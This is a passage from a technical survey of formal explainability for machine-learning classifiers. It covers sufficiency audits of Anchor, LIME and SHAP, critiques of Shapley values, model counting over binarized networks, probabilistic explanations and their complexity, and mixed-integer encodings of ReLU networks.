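Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation optimistic if it is not sufficient, pessimistic if it is sufficient but contains redundant features, and realistic if it is an AXp. Their five datasets concern income (adult), bad loans (lending), reoffending (recidivism and compas) and credit risk (german). They trained an XGBoost model on each dataset, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, then explained the prediction for every distinct input.

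LIME requires the number of features in an explanation to be set in advance. Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the size of an AXp that the solver had already found for the same prediction, but gave Anchor no such hint. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020) added results for SHAP and renamed the verdicts incorrect, redundant and correct. He does not state how he turned SHAP's weights into sets of features, which makes the SHAP figures harder to interpret. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of optimistic, pessimistic and realistic explanations, in that order.

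| Dataset | Inputs | Anchor | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5 / 1.6 / 17.9 | 61.3 / 7.9 / 30.8 | 70.7 / 10.2 / 19.1 |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| compas | 778 | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

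The results differ far more between datasets than between tools. Over all 15,467 inputs, 64% of Anchor's explanations are optimistic, compared with 61% for LIME and 58% for SHAP. Anchor's developers had used three of these datasets to show that it improves on LIME, but no tool is clearly best in the audit.

The length of the explanations accounts for much of the pattern. On lending, the smallest AXps average 1.4 features and Anchor's explanations average 1.3, so a short rule is often enough. On german, the smallest AXps average 6.3 features but Anchor's explanations average only 2.2, so almost none of Anchor's explanations could be sufficient, whichever features they included.

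On every dataset except german, checking an explanation took less time than Anchor needed to produce it, and average check times ranged from 0.05 to 0.17 seconds. On german, a check took 1.33 seconds and a repair took 8.26 seconds. Replacing a failed explanation with a smallest AXp took 63 seconds on german because the program has to start from scratch.

### Counterexamples that cannot occur

One objection to these verdicts is that Anchor accepts some exceptions by design. A user may be satisfied with a rule that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers, but the audit classes a rule as optimistic if it has even one counterexample. The audit does not distinguish a rule with one exception from a rule with a million, because it does not count the counterexamples.

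The counterexamples may also be impossible. The adult dataset records marital status and household relationship as separate features, so the solver can refute an explanation with an input that lists someone as both unmarried and a husband. Such a counterexample doesn't show an error in a tool whose explanations are meant to hold only for realistic inputs near the instance.

Ignatiev doubts that local explanations are much use to a human decision maker. The pit viper example supports this view, since the toad is a real animal in the dataset and a user of Anchor's rule could not know that the rule does not apply to toads. Ignatiev adds that a solver can restrict its search if only part of the feature space matters, but this requires a description of that part, which the 2019 audit did not have.

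### Learning which inputs are possible

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, obtain such a description from the training data. Their program ignores the column with the classes and treats one feature at a time as if it were the class. If that feature is marital status, a MaxSAT solver looks for short rules that predict it from the other features and have no exceptions in the data. One such rule is "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married", which becomes the clause:

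(relationship ≠ husband) ∨ (status = married)

The same clause also expresses the rule "if the status is not married, then the relationship is not husband". The program therefore blocks each clause after finding it, so that it doesn't learn the same rule again when it moves on to another feature.

Let φ(x) mean that the input x satisfies all the learned rules. A candidate X now fails only if the solver can find a counterexample that obeys them:

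∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ∧ φ(x) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

Such rules can make more sets of features sufficient, as the clause about guarantors did in the loan model, but never fewer. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision list that predicts a high income for anyone who is married, a low income for any other man who is not recorded as a husband, and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man recorded as "not in family", the AXp consists of his status, relationship and sex. If a rule states that every man who is "not in family" is separated, his relationship and sex are enough.

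AXps therefore tend to get shorter. On the boosted trees for adult, the average size of the smallest AXps fell from 5.0 features to 2.8. The average size of the smallest CXps rose from 1.1 features to 2.1, because many changes to a single feature would break a rule. The duality between AXps and CXps still holds if the instance satisfies the rules.

With the rules, a feature can also explain a prediction only because it implies the values of other features. Yu and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 if at least two of its three yes-or-no features are 1. Suppose the input is (1,1,0), and in the data the first two features are always 1 when the third is 0. Then {3} is an AXp only because it implies that the other two features are 1, even though the 0 in feature 3 itself counts against the prediction. To let users judge such cases, the program can find which rules an explanation depends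 on by running the deletion algorithm on the rules instead of the features.

### How far the rules rescue the tools

Yu and colleagues repeated the audit on 24 public datasets, most in several versions, with numerical features divided into four, five or six intervals. They tested decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can take only two values. For LIME and SHAP, they kept only the features whose weights supported the prediction. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed the check, first without the rules and then with them.

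| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |

The objection about impossible inputs is therefore largely right for Anchor. On boosted trees, most of its failures disappear when the solver is restricted to inputs that follow known patterns in the data. Even then, more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations fail, as do well over a third of LIME's.

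These percentages are not comparable with the percentages of realistic explanations in the first audit, because here an explanation only has to be sufficient. Keeping every feature with a supporting weight can produce a long list, which is more likely to be sufficient. Yu and colleagues found that the great majority of the sufficient explanations were not minimal, and many were much longer than necessary. SHAP's 94% on boosted trees is therefore partly due to how they turned weights into sets of features.

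The rules may also exclude real inputs. A typical rule held for about 99% of the data that the program had not seen, but there were almost 2,000 rules per dataset. If these averages applied to a single dataset, a new input would break more than a dozen rules on average, and the solver could not use it as a counterexample. The solver can still use an impossible combination of values as a counterexample if no short rule excludes it. The true share of correct explanations could therefore be higher or lower than the figures with rules.

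Speed is little reason to prefer the heuristic tools on these models. Computing an exact AXp for a boosted-tree prediction took 80 milliseconds on average, compared with 98 for LIME, 351 for Anchor and 6 for SHAP. For the binarized networks, the exact method took 0.2 seconds, while the other tools took between 11 seconds and three minutes.

### Importance scores and relevance

People often use SHAP's weights to rank features rather than to select a set of them, and checking for sufficiency does not test a ranking. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva proposed comparing the weights with relevance, which a program can decide exactly. An irrelevant feature, meaning one that occurs in no AXp of the instance, should get a weight of zero, and it should certainly not outrank a relevant one. The test uses exact Shapley values for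 small models, so sampling errors do not affect the result.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* gives an example with four binary features. The model outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. For the instance (1,1,1,1), the output is 0. It stays 0 for either value of x₄ as long as the first three features are 1, but if any of those three can vary, the output can change to 1. The only AXp is therefore {1,2,3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

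To compute the Shapley values, take the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on the features fixed so far. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in this number when the feature becomes fixed, taken over all possible orders of fixing the features. For feature 4, the changes are:

| Features already fixed | Average with x₄ free | Average with x₄ = 1 | Change |
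|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one of the other three | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two of the other three | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all of the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has the same weight, so feature 4 gets 11/64, or about 0.17. The relevant features get about −0.12 each, so feature 4 has the largest absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

Feature 4 has no effect in the last row of the table, the only row in which the other features all have the instance's values. Its score comes entirely from inputs in which at least one other feature may differ from the instance. A Shapley value includes such inputs by definition, whereas relevance depends on which sets of fixed values guarantee this particular prediction.

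Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, so the example is not isolated. They conclude that the scores can mislead people about the causes of a prediction. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

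### Replies on behalf of SHAP

In recent work, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledge SHAP's reported limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness" and to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. Citation counts can't, but a discovery that others have confirmed independently would be some evidence that SHAP's scores are often useful, though it would not help a user recognise the cases in which they aren't.

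A critic could also object that the counterexamples are small and artificial. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers this with the large number of counterexamples found. They show that the problem exists, but not how often it affects models trained on real data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of the affected functions as an open question.

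SHAP can also mislead when a model's output is a number. Létoffé and colleagues give an example to address the objection that class labels are an unfair test of SHAP, since a feature can shift a model's score without changing the class. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, it is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −0.5 when x₂ = 0. For the input (1,1), feature 1 alone guarantees the exact output. Fixing it first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel out, so feature 1 gets a score of 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 gets 0.25. They also construct continuous models with the same defect.

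The strongest defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. They satisfy their axioms in all these examples, including the one that gives zero to a feature with no influence, because feature 4 in the Boolean example does influence the output on other inputs. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* defends relevance as the standard because it follows a definition of abduction that logicians have used since the 1990s. That is a good reason to use relevance, but it doesn't rule out other standards. Still, a user who takes the top-ranked feature to be the reason for a prediction is asking about relevance, and for that user the ranking can be badly wrong.

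Estimation errors are a separate problem. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports that SHAP marked some inputs as relevant although all their connections to the network's hidden layer had a weight of zero. Such inputs cannot affect the output, so their exact Shapley values would be zero.

### Scores based on sufficiency

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value it divides among the features. A set of fixed features is worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. A feature's score is the share of all orderings of the features in which fixing that feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Political scientists measure voting power in much the same way, by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

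In the Boolean example, features 1, 2 and 3 get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. The loan applicant (1,1,1) has the AXps {1,2} and {1,3}, so steady income gets 2/3 and the guarantor and collateral get 1/6 each. Ordinary Shapley values rank the features the same way for this applicant, with 11/24 for income and 1/12 for each of the others.

Under the new definition, a feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores therefore pass the relevance test by construction, but this doesn't show that people find them more useful. They also don't depend on which numbers are used to label the classes, so they work for classes that have no natural order.

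Computing the scores exactly would take a very large number of sufficiency checks, so the tool nuSHAP estimates them from a sample of orders. For complex models, it also replaces the solver's check with a much weaker one, which counts a set as sufficient if no input in a given sample refutes it. The resulting scores are not guaranteed for the whole feature space.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, giving nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had used. They scored the agreement between the two tools' top five features from 0 to 1. The average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on iris, which has only four features, and 0.70 for another on mux6. It was between 0.05 and 0.17 for boosted trees, and 0.00 for a neural network on MNIST. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which fits the larger models but not the decision trees. On MNIST,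 nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281, but SHAP was faster on several of the small datasets.

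## Counting the exceptions to an explanation of a binarized neural network

An explanation that holds for 99.9% of the inputs it covers fails a sufficiency check, and so does one that holds for half of them. A program has to count the exceptions to tell the two apart.

The precision of a candidate explanation X is the share of agreeing inputs that get the same prediction as the instance:

precision(X) = (inputs that agree with the instance on X and get class c) / (inputs that agree with the instance on X)

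Suppose a candidate leaves ten yes-or-no features free, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of values. If 51 combinations change the prediction, the other 973 leave it the same, so the precision is 973/1,024, or about 95%. A sufficient set has a precision of 100%. In the loan model, three of the four applicants with a steady income get the loan, so {1} has a precision of 75%.

With a hundred free features, no program can check every combination. A model counter instead computes how many assignments satisfy a formula (in logic, a "model" is a satisfying assignment). Counting is harder than deciding satisfiability. It is #P-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The method therefore first requires a classifier that translates well into clauses, and binarized neural networks are a natural choice.

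### From neurons to cardinality constraints

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a binarized network, the weights and the neurons' outputs are all +1 or −1, which saves memory and suits small devices. Networks with real-valued weights need solvers other than SAT solvers.

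Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to translate such a network into clauses exactly. The obstacle is that each neuron rescales its sum with real numbers learned in training before it outputs the sign. One of their examples has two inputs, with weights +1 and −1, and outputs +1 when

0.12 × (x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 + 0.1)/2 + 0.1 ≥ 0

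Solving for the inputs gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27, to two decimals. The left side is always a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to −1 never changes the neuron's output and leaves only whole numbers in the condition. If "true" stands for +1 and "false" for −1, the condition becomes "at least one of x₁ and ¬x₂ is true".

Every neuron reduces to a condition of this kind, called a cardinality constraint. The output is true exactly when at least k of the n inputs are true, where an input with weight −1 appears negated. A sequential counter expresses this in clauses. It has a variable r(i,j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals l₁, …, lᵢ are true:

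r(i,j) ↔ r(i−1,j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i−1,j−1))

A neuron with 25 inputs and a threshold of 13 needs up to 325 such variables. Comparing the classes' scores in the last layer also reduces to cardinality constraints.

The extra variables need more care here than in a satisfiability check, because a model counter would count an input several times if that input allowed several settings of them. In a sequential counter encoding, the inputs determine every extra variable, so each input gives exactly one satisfying assignment. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves a similar property for a different encoding built from sorting circuits. Some model counters can also ignore the extra variables and count only distinct inputs.

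### Estimating a count with random parity constraints

ApproxMC, which Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity constraints until few enough solutions remain to list. For each constraint, the program picks a random subset of the variables and requires the number of true ones to be either even or odd, with equal probability. Any given solution satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2. As *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) explains, this holds independently for any two solutions, so the constraint tends to split the solutions evenly.

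After m constraints, about one solution in 2ᵐ remains. A SAT solver finds the remaining solutions one at a time, excluding each before it looks for the next. If it finds n, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. In the example with 973 solutions, about 30 should remain after five constraints. If the solver finds 31, the estimate is 31 × 32 = 992. The program repeats this with new random constraints and reports the median estimate.

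The user sets a tolerance ε and a permitted error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is 973, these settings guarantee only that the estimate has at least an 80% chance of falling between 541 and 1,751, which is little help when there are 1,024 inputs in total.

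The same tolerance is far more informative if the program counts the exceptions. Its estimate of the 51 exceptions would be between 28 and 92, giving a precision between 91% and 97%.

Random sampling is a simpler way to estimate precision. To be within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a program needs 738 random inputs that agree with the candidate. To be within one point, it needs 18,445. Neither number depends on the size of the model. But if the inputs also have to obey certain rules, and few random inputs do, the program has to discard nearly all of its samples. A model counter can instead take the rules as additional clauses.

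### Anchor's precision against the count

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues used ApproxMC to test the precision that Anchor reports for its rules. They trained a binarized network on each of the adult, lending and recidivism datasets. The networks had three internal blocks and an output block, with an average of 25 neurons per layer, and were about as accurate as the boosted trees that Anchor's developers had used.

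For each dataset, Anchor explained 300 randomly chosen predictions, with a required precision of 0.95. The counter then received a formula that combined the network, the rule and a description of the permitted inputs. The rule's precision is the fraction of solutions that have the predicted class. The table shows the average difference between Anchor's figure for precision and the counted one. "Near the instance" means that an input may differ from the instance on at most half of the features outside the rule.

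| Dataset | Network accuracy | Clauses | Difference, all inputs | Difference, near the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.83 | 80,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 0.63 | 290,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| adult | 0.82 | 202,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Anchor's own precision estimates averaged more than 0.99, so the counts put the average precision at about 0.86 for lending, 0.74 for recidivism and 0.65 for adult. In the exact audit of boosted trees, Anchor's rules had a counterexample more often on recidivism than on adult, but here Anchor overestimates precision more on adult. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but a high failure rate need not mean that each failed rule has many exceptions.

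These figures depend on ApproxMC being more accurate than it is guaranteed to be. With a tolerance of 0.8, each count can be off by a factor of up to 1.8, and a ratio of two counts by up to 3.24. Narodytska and colleagues justify this tolerance with earlier tests in which the observed error was only 0.037, and they report similar errors for ratios in preliminary experiments.

They conclude that Anchor's precision is unrealistically high on several datasets. However, Anchor defines precision as an average over a distribution of samples, while the count weights every permitted combination of values equally. A rule could hold for 99% of Anchor's samples and 65% of all combinations even if Anchor's estimate had no error. Restricting the count to inputs near the instance removes only part of this difference, because the neighbourhood is wide. With ten free yes-or-no features, it would still contain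 638 of the 1,024 combinations.

The paper gives no running times, and it acknowledges that sampling would have been very efficient for the counts over all inputs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the computation needed. It reports that translating a network with a few hundred neurons into clauses can easily produce millions of variables and clauses. Its version of ApproxMC handles each neuron's cardinality constraint directly instead of translating it into clauses.

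They tested the new counter on 960 questions about robustness, each about how many inputs within a certain distance of a given one get a different prediction. Each answer had to come with a certificate that a separate program could check. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per question, the counter produced certified answers to 86% of the questions, compared with 4% for the best version based on clauses. The certificates also exposed a bug in their own solver that would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

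### Explanations that may have exceptions

Once a program can measure precision, a user can ask for a small set of features that reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. These probabilistic explanations can be far smaller than sufficient ones. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. Feature 1 has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the model outputs 1 if the total is at least 1,250. When all the features are 1, every sufficient set with no redundant features contains feature 1 and 250 others. Yet feature 1 alone has a precision of more than 99.9999%, because about half of the other 999 features are 1 in a typical random input.

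The drawback is the loss of monotonicity. The model (¬x₁) ∨ x₂ outputs 1 for the instance (1,1). A single binarized neuron with weights −1 and +1 can compute this function.

| Fixed features | Agreeing inputs with output 1 | Precision | Passes at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | yes |
| {1} | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | no |
| {2} | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | yes |
| {1,2} | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | yes |

At a threshold of 0.7, the empty set passes, but adding feature 1 makes it fail. The value x₁ = 1 counts against the prediction, so fixing it removes two inputs that had output 1. The empty set passes because more than 70% of all inputs have output 1. A user who wants an informative explanation has to set the threshold above that share.

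Trying to remove one feature at a time no longer proves that an explanation is minimal. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a decision tree with three binary features, a threshold of 5/8 and the instance (1,1,1). The tree outputs 1 unless exactly two features are 1. Freeing any one feature adds an input with output 0, which lowers the precision to 1/2, so the deletion algorithm keeps all three. But the tree outputs 1 for five of the eight possible inputs, so the empty set has a precision of 5/8 and meets the threshold.

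Precision is monotone when averaged over all inputs rather than computed for a single instance, as Bassan and colleagues prove for explanations of a whole model. For (¬x₁) ∨ x₂, fixing feature 1 lowers the precision at (1,1) from 0.75 to 0.5 but raises the average over the four inputs from 0.625 to 0.75.

### How hard the search becomes

Two papers from 2019, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* and *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, determine how hard it is to decide whether a probabilistic explanation of a given size exists. For Boolean circuits and thresholds of at least 1/2 and below 1, the problem is NP^PP-complete. PP contains questions such as "Do more than half of all assignments satisfy this formula?", and NP^PP contains the questions that an NP algorithm could answer using a solver for PP. Here, the NP part guesses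 a set of features and the PP part checks its precision.

Approximating the smallest set is also hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, where d is the number of features in the model. Returning all the features is already within a factor of d whenever the smallest set is not empty, so a polynomial-time algorithm cannot guarantee much better than this trivial answer.

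Computing precision is easy in a decision tree. For each leaf of the same class, a program multiplies the numbers of values that the free features can take on the way to that leaf, then adds up the products. In Marques-Silva's example tree, a candidate explanation allows 16 inputs, 14 of which keep the class, so its precision is 87.5%. But Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a smallest probabilistic explanation of a tree is NP-hard at every fixed threshold. Finding one from which no group of features can be dropped is also NP-hard when the threshold is part of the input, although the same task takes only polynomial time for sufficient sets.

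| Model | Precision of a given set | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest probabilistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | #P-hard to compute exactly | polynomial time | no polynomial-time algorithm unless #P is easy |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Neural network | #P-hard to compute exactly | hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | NP^PP-hard |

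Limiting the search to very short explanations does not generally make the problem easy either. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number k of features allowed, even for monotone networks and a threshold of 1. An algorithm whose running time is exponential only in k is therefore unlikely to exist.

The problem is easier for monotone trees, where raising a feature never lowers the class. For a positive prediction, fixing a feature at 1 can never lower the precision, and fixing one at 0 can never raise it. The program can therefore drop all the zeros and run the deletion algorithm on the rest, where monotonicity holds. Arenas and colleagues also found that SAT solvers can handle practical cases of the general problem, though the formula then has to include the arithmetic of the probabilities.

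### Locally minimal explanations

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, use a weaker property. A set of features is locally minimal if its precision reaches the threshold but would fall below it if any single feature were removed. The deletion algorithm finds such a set when it estimates the precision instead of using the solver to check sufficiency. With m features to try, each estimate is allowed a failure probability of at most δ/m, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

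The order of removal matters even more than before. In one example, a tree with three features, the only AXp of the instance contains all three. At a threshold of 0.7, removing feature 3 first leaves {1,2}, with a precision of 0.75, and neither of these can then be removed. Removing feature 1 and then feature 2 leaves {3}, with a precision of exactly 0.7. The program therefore uses sampling to rank the features and tries to remove the least important ones first. It can also start from an AXp, which leaves fewer features to test.

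For decision trees, settling for local minimality makes almost no difference in practice. Izza and colleagues cite a result from *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) that 99.8% of the locally minimal explanations were fully minimal. In their own comparison on eight datasets, the average length of locally minimal explanations was always within 0.2 features of the average for the smallest explanations.

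They then applied the method to random forests with a precision threshold of 0.95, estimating precision by sampling. On the german dataset, the average explanation shrank from 12.3 features for an AXp to 3.2, with an average precision of 0.97. It shrank from 21.5 to 2.9 on ionosphere, but only from 6.8 to 6.4 on parity5+5. A parity function depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so freeing a single relevant feature lowers the precision to one half.

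The experiments on binarized networks used approximate counting and a threshold of 0.99. Each network distinguished two handwritten digits in black-and-white images from MNIST. The table shows averages over 100 images for five of the seven digit pairs, with a limit of 600 seconds per explanation.

| Digits | AXp, pixels | AXp, seconds | Probabilistic, pixels | Probabilistic, seconds | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
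| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 | 10.1 | 345 | 11 |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 0.52 | 9.0 | 126 | 0 |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 0.47 | 12.0 | 28 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 | 0.48 | 11.8 | 118 | 0 |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 0.47 | 9.8 | 88 | 0 |

The explanations have a third to two thirds fewer pixels but take roughly 60 to 680 times as long to compute. Izza and colleagues recommend sampling for thresholds up to about 0.97, where both methods gave similar results, and counting for higher ones. They argue that the counter's guarantee is stronger because it limits the error to a proportion of the count instead of a fixed amount. The advantage is slight in their setting because they count the inputs for which the prediction stays the same. When almost all inputs do this, an error of 1% of the count is nearly the same as an error of one percentage point.

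### A threshold that need not be exact

For linear classifiers, Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the hardness by changing the question slightly. Their example is a bank customer who asks for an explanation with a precision of 95%. The customer would hardly mind getting 94.9997%, but the exact problem is hard because it requires telling these two numbers apart.

Choosing the features is easy. Take a model with the weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 that outputs 1 if the total is at least 5. For the instance (1,0,0,1,1), the total is 6. Each feature's score is the size of its weight, with a plus sign if the feature's value supports the prediction and a minus sign if it counts against it. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Adding the features from the highest score down raises the precision as follows:

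| Fixed features | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| {1} | 50% |
| {1,3} | 87.5% |
| {1,3,4} | 100% |

No other pair does better than {1,3}, and the same is true for every size. Therefore, {1,3} is a smallest explanation for a threshold of 80%.

With d features, there are only d + 1 such sets to consider, and sampling can estimate the precision of each. An estimate leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold is very close to the true precision of one of these sets. To make this unlikely, the algorithm picks the threshold at random from a narrow range around the one requested. Its running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is half the width of the range and δ is the permitted error probability. A bank that needs a precision of at least 95% can centre the range slightly higher. According to Subercaseaux and colleagues, linear models are the first class with such a result,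 and the relaxed problem remains hard for decision trees.

### Which inputs to count

Counting gives every combination of values the same weight, and a different distribution can change the precision substantially. In the loan model, a steady income has a precision of 75% if half of the applicants with a steady income have a guarantor and, independently, half have collateral. If only 10% have a guarantor and, again independently, 20% have collateral, 72% have neither, and the precision drops to 28%. A sufficient set has no exceptions, so its precision is 100% under every distribution.

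The linear-model algorithm also depends on the distribution. Its ranking of the features assumes that they are independent and equally likely to be 1. Otherwise, a feature with a large weight may hardly need fixing, because it nearly always has the instance's value.

One remedy is to count only inputs that can occur. The formula in the 2019 study can include constraints that define valid inputs, although Narodytska and colleagues left the problem of describing those inputs to later research. The rules that Yu and colleagues learned from training data could serve as these constraints. They would exclude an unmarried husband, for example, but the count would still give a rare applicant the same weight as a common one.

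Precision can also be measured over the dataset itself, as the share of matching rows with the same prediction. This accounts for correlations between features and makes the precision of any one set of features easy to compute. But Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimal explanation of a single prediction is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Also, a large set of features may match only the instance's own row, which gives it a precision of 1 even if the model changes its prediction on most of the matching inputs outside the dataset.

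## Explanations of neural networks within a distance of the input

Most neural networks have real-valued weights, so the rounding that turns a binarized neuron into a counting condition does not work for them. A solver must handle real numbers and on-off choices at the same time. SMT solvers and solvers for mixed-integer programs can do this, but they have worked only on very small networks when an explanation must hold for every possible input. Researchers have handled larger networks by checking only whether an explanation holds for all inputs close to the instance.

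### One equation and one choice per unit

The most common kind of neuron is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum plus a constant if the result is positive, and 0 otherwise. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two units:

y₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)

y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1)

To make this a complete classifier, suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the network predicts "yes" if 4y₁ > y₂ and "no" otherwise. For the instance (1,0), y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 2, so the prediction is "yes".

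The encoding gives each unit one linear equation and one variable z that can only be 0 or 1. For the first unit, the constraints are:

2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y₁ − s₁, with y₁ ≥ 0 and s₁ ≥ 0

z₁ = 0 → s₁ ≤ 0

z₁ = 1 → y₁ ≤ 0

If z₁ = 0, the unit is on, so s₁ has to be 0 and y₁ equals the sum. If z₁ = 1, the unit is off, so y₁ has to be 0 and s₁ equals the absolute value of the negative sum. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so repeating these constraints for each layer describes the whole network. Many networks end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The encoding can omit this layer because softmax never changes which score is highest.

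To check the candidate {1}, the program adds x₁ = 1 and the condition for a "no", 4y₁ ≤ y₂. The solver can then return x₂ = 1, which gives y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 3, so {1} is not sufficient. The candidate {2} fails at (0,0), so the only AXp is {1,2}.

Once the solver has decided which units are on, only linear constraints remain, and these are quick to solve. The difficulty is that a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, which is over a million for 20 units. A solver can usually skip many of them. In the example, the second unit's sum is always positive, so that unit is always on and the solver can skip the patterns in which it is off.

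### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this encoding in 2019 on networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. They used 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and allowed 30 minutes per dataset to explain all its instances. The mixed-integer solver CPLEX found an AXp for every instance, taking less than a second on average and never more than 2.75 seconds. The SMT solver Yices failed on one dataset and needed up to a minute for a single explanation on another. Ignatiev and colleagues describe CPLEX as consistently faster, although Yices had the lower average time on two datasets, heart-statlog and voting.

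The explanations were long, containing 60.5% of the features on average. Searching for the smallest explanations often reduced the length only slightly. On the glass dataset, for instance, it reduced the average from 7.82 features to 7.68. The search ran out of time on three datasets.

For one Republican in the voting data, four separately trained networks gave AXps of three to five votes, whereas explanations of Shih and colleagues' Bayesian classifier needed at least nine. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. However, the comparison is between different models, so it shows only that these networks depended on fewer votes for this prediction.

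Predictions on images were much harder to explain. The networks had 15 or 20 units and distinguished two handwritten digits from MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. CPLEX took 53 seconds on average to find an AXp, and the average explanation contained 64% of the pixels, or about 500. No SMT solver found an AXp for any image within an hour, and no solver, including CPLEX, found a smallest explanation in that time.

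The order in which the program removed pixels also visibly affected the explanations. When it started at the top left corner, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation is logically correct but gives a person little idea why the image shows a 1. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave more plausible pictures.

In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva says there have been "no observable improvements since then" for AXps of neural networks without a distance limit. Binarized networks are a partial exception, since Izza and colleagues computed AXps for them in about half a second.

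### Requiring the prediction to hold only nearby

A candidate X is sufficient within a distance ε if every nearby input that agrees with the instance on X gets the same prediction:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = c

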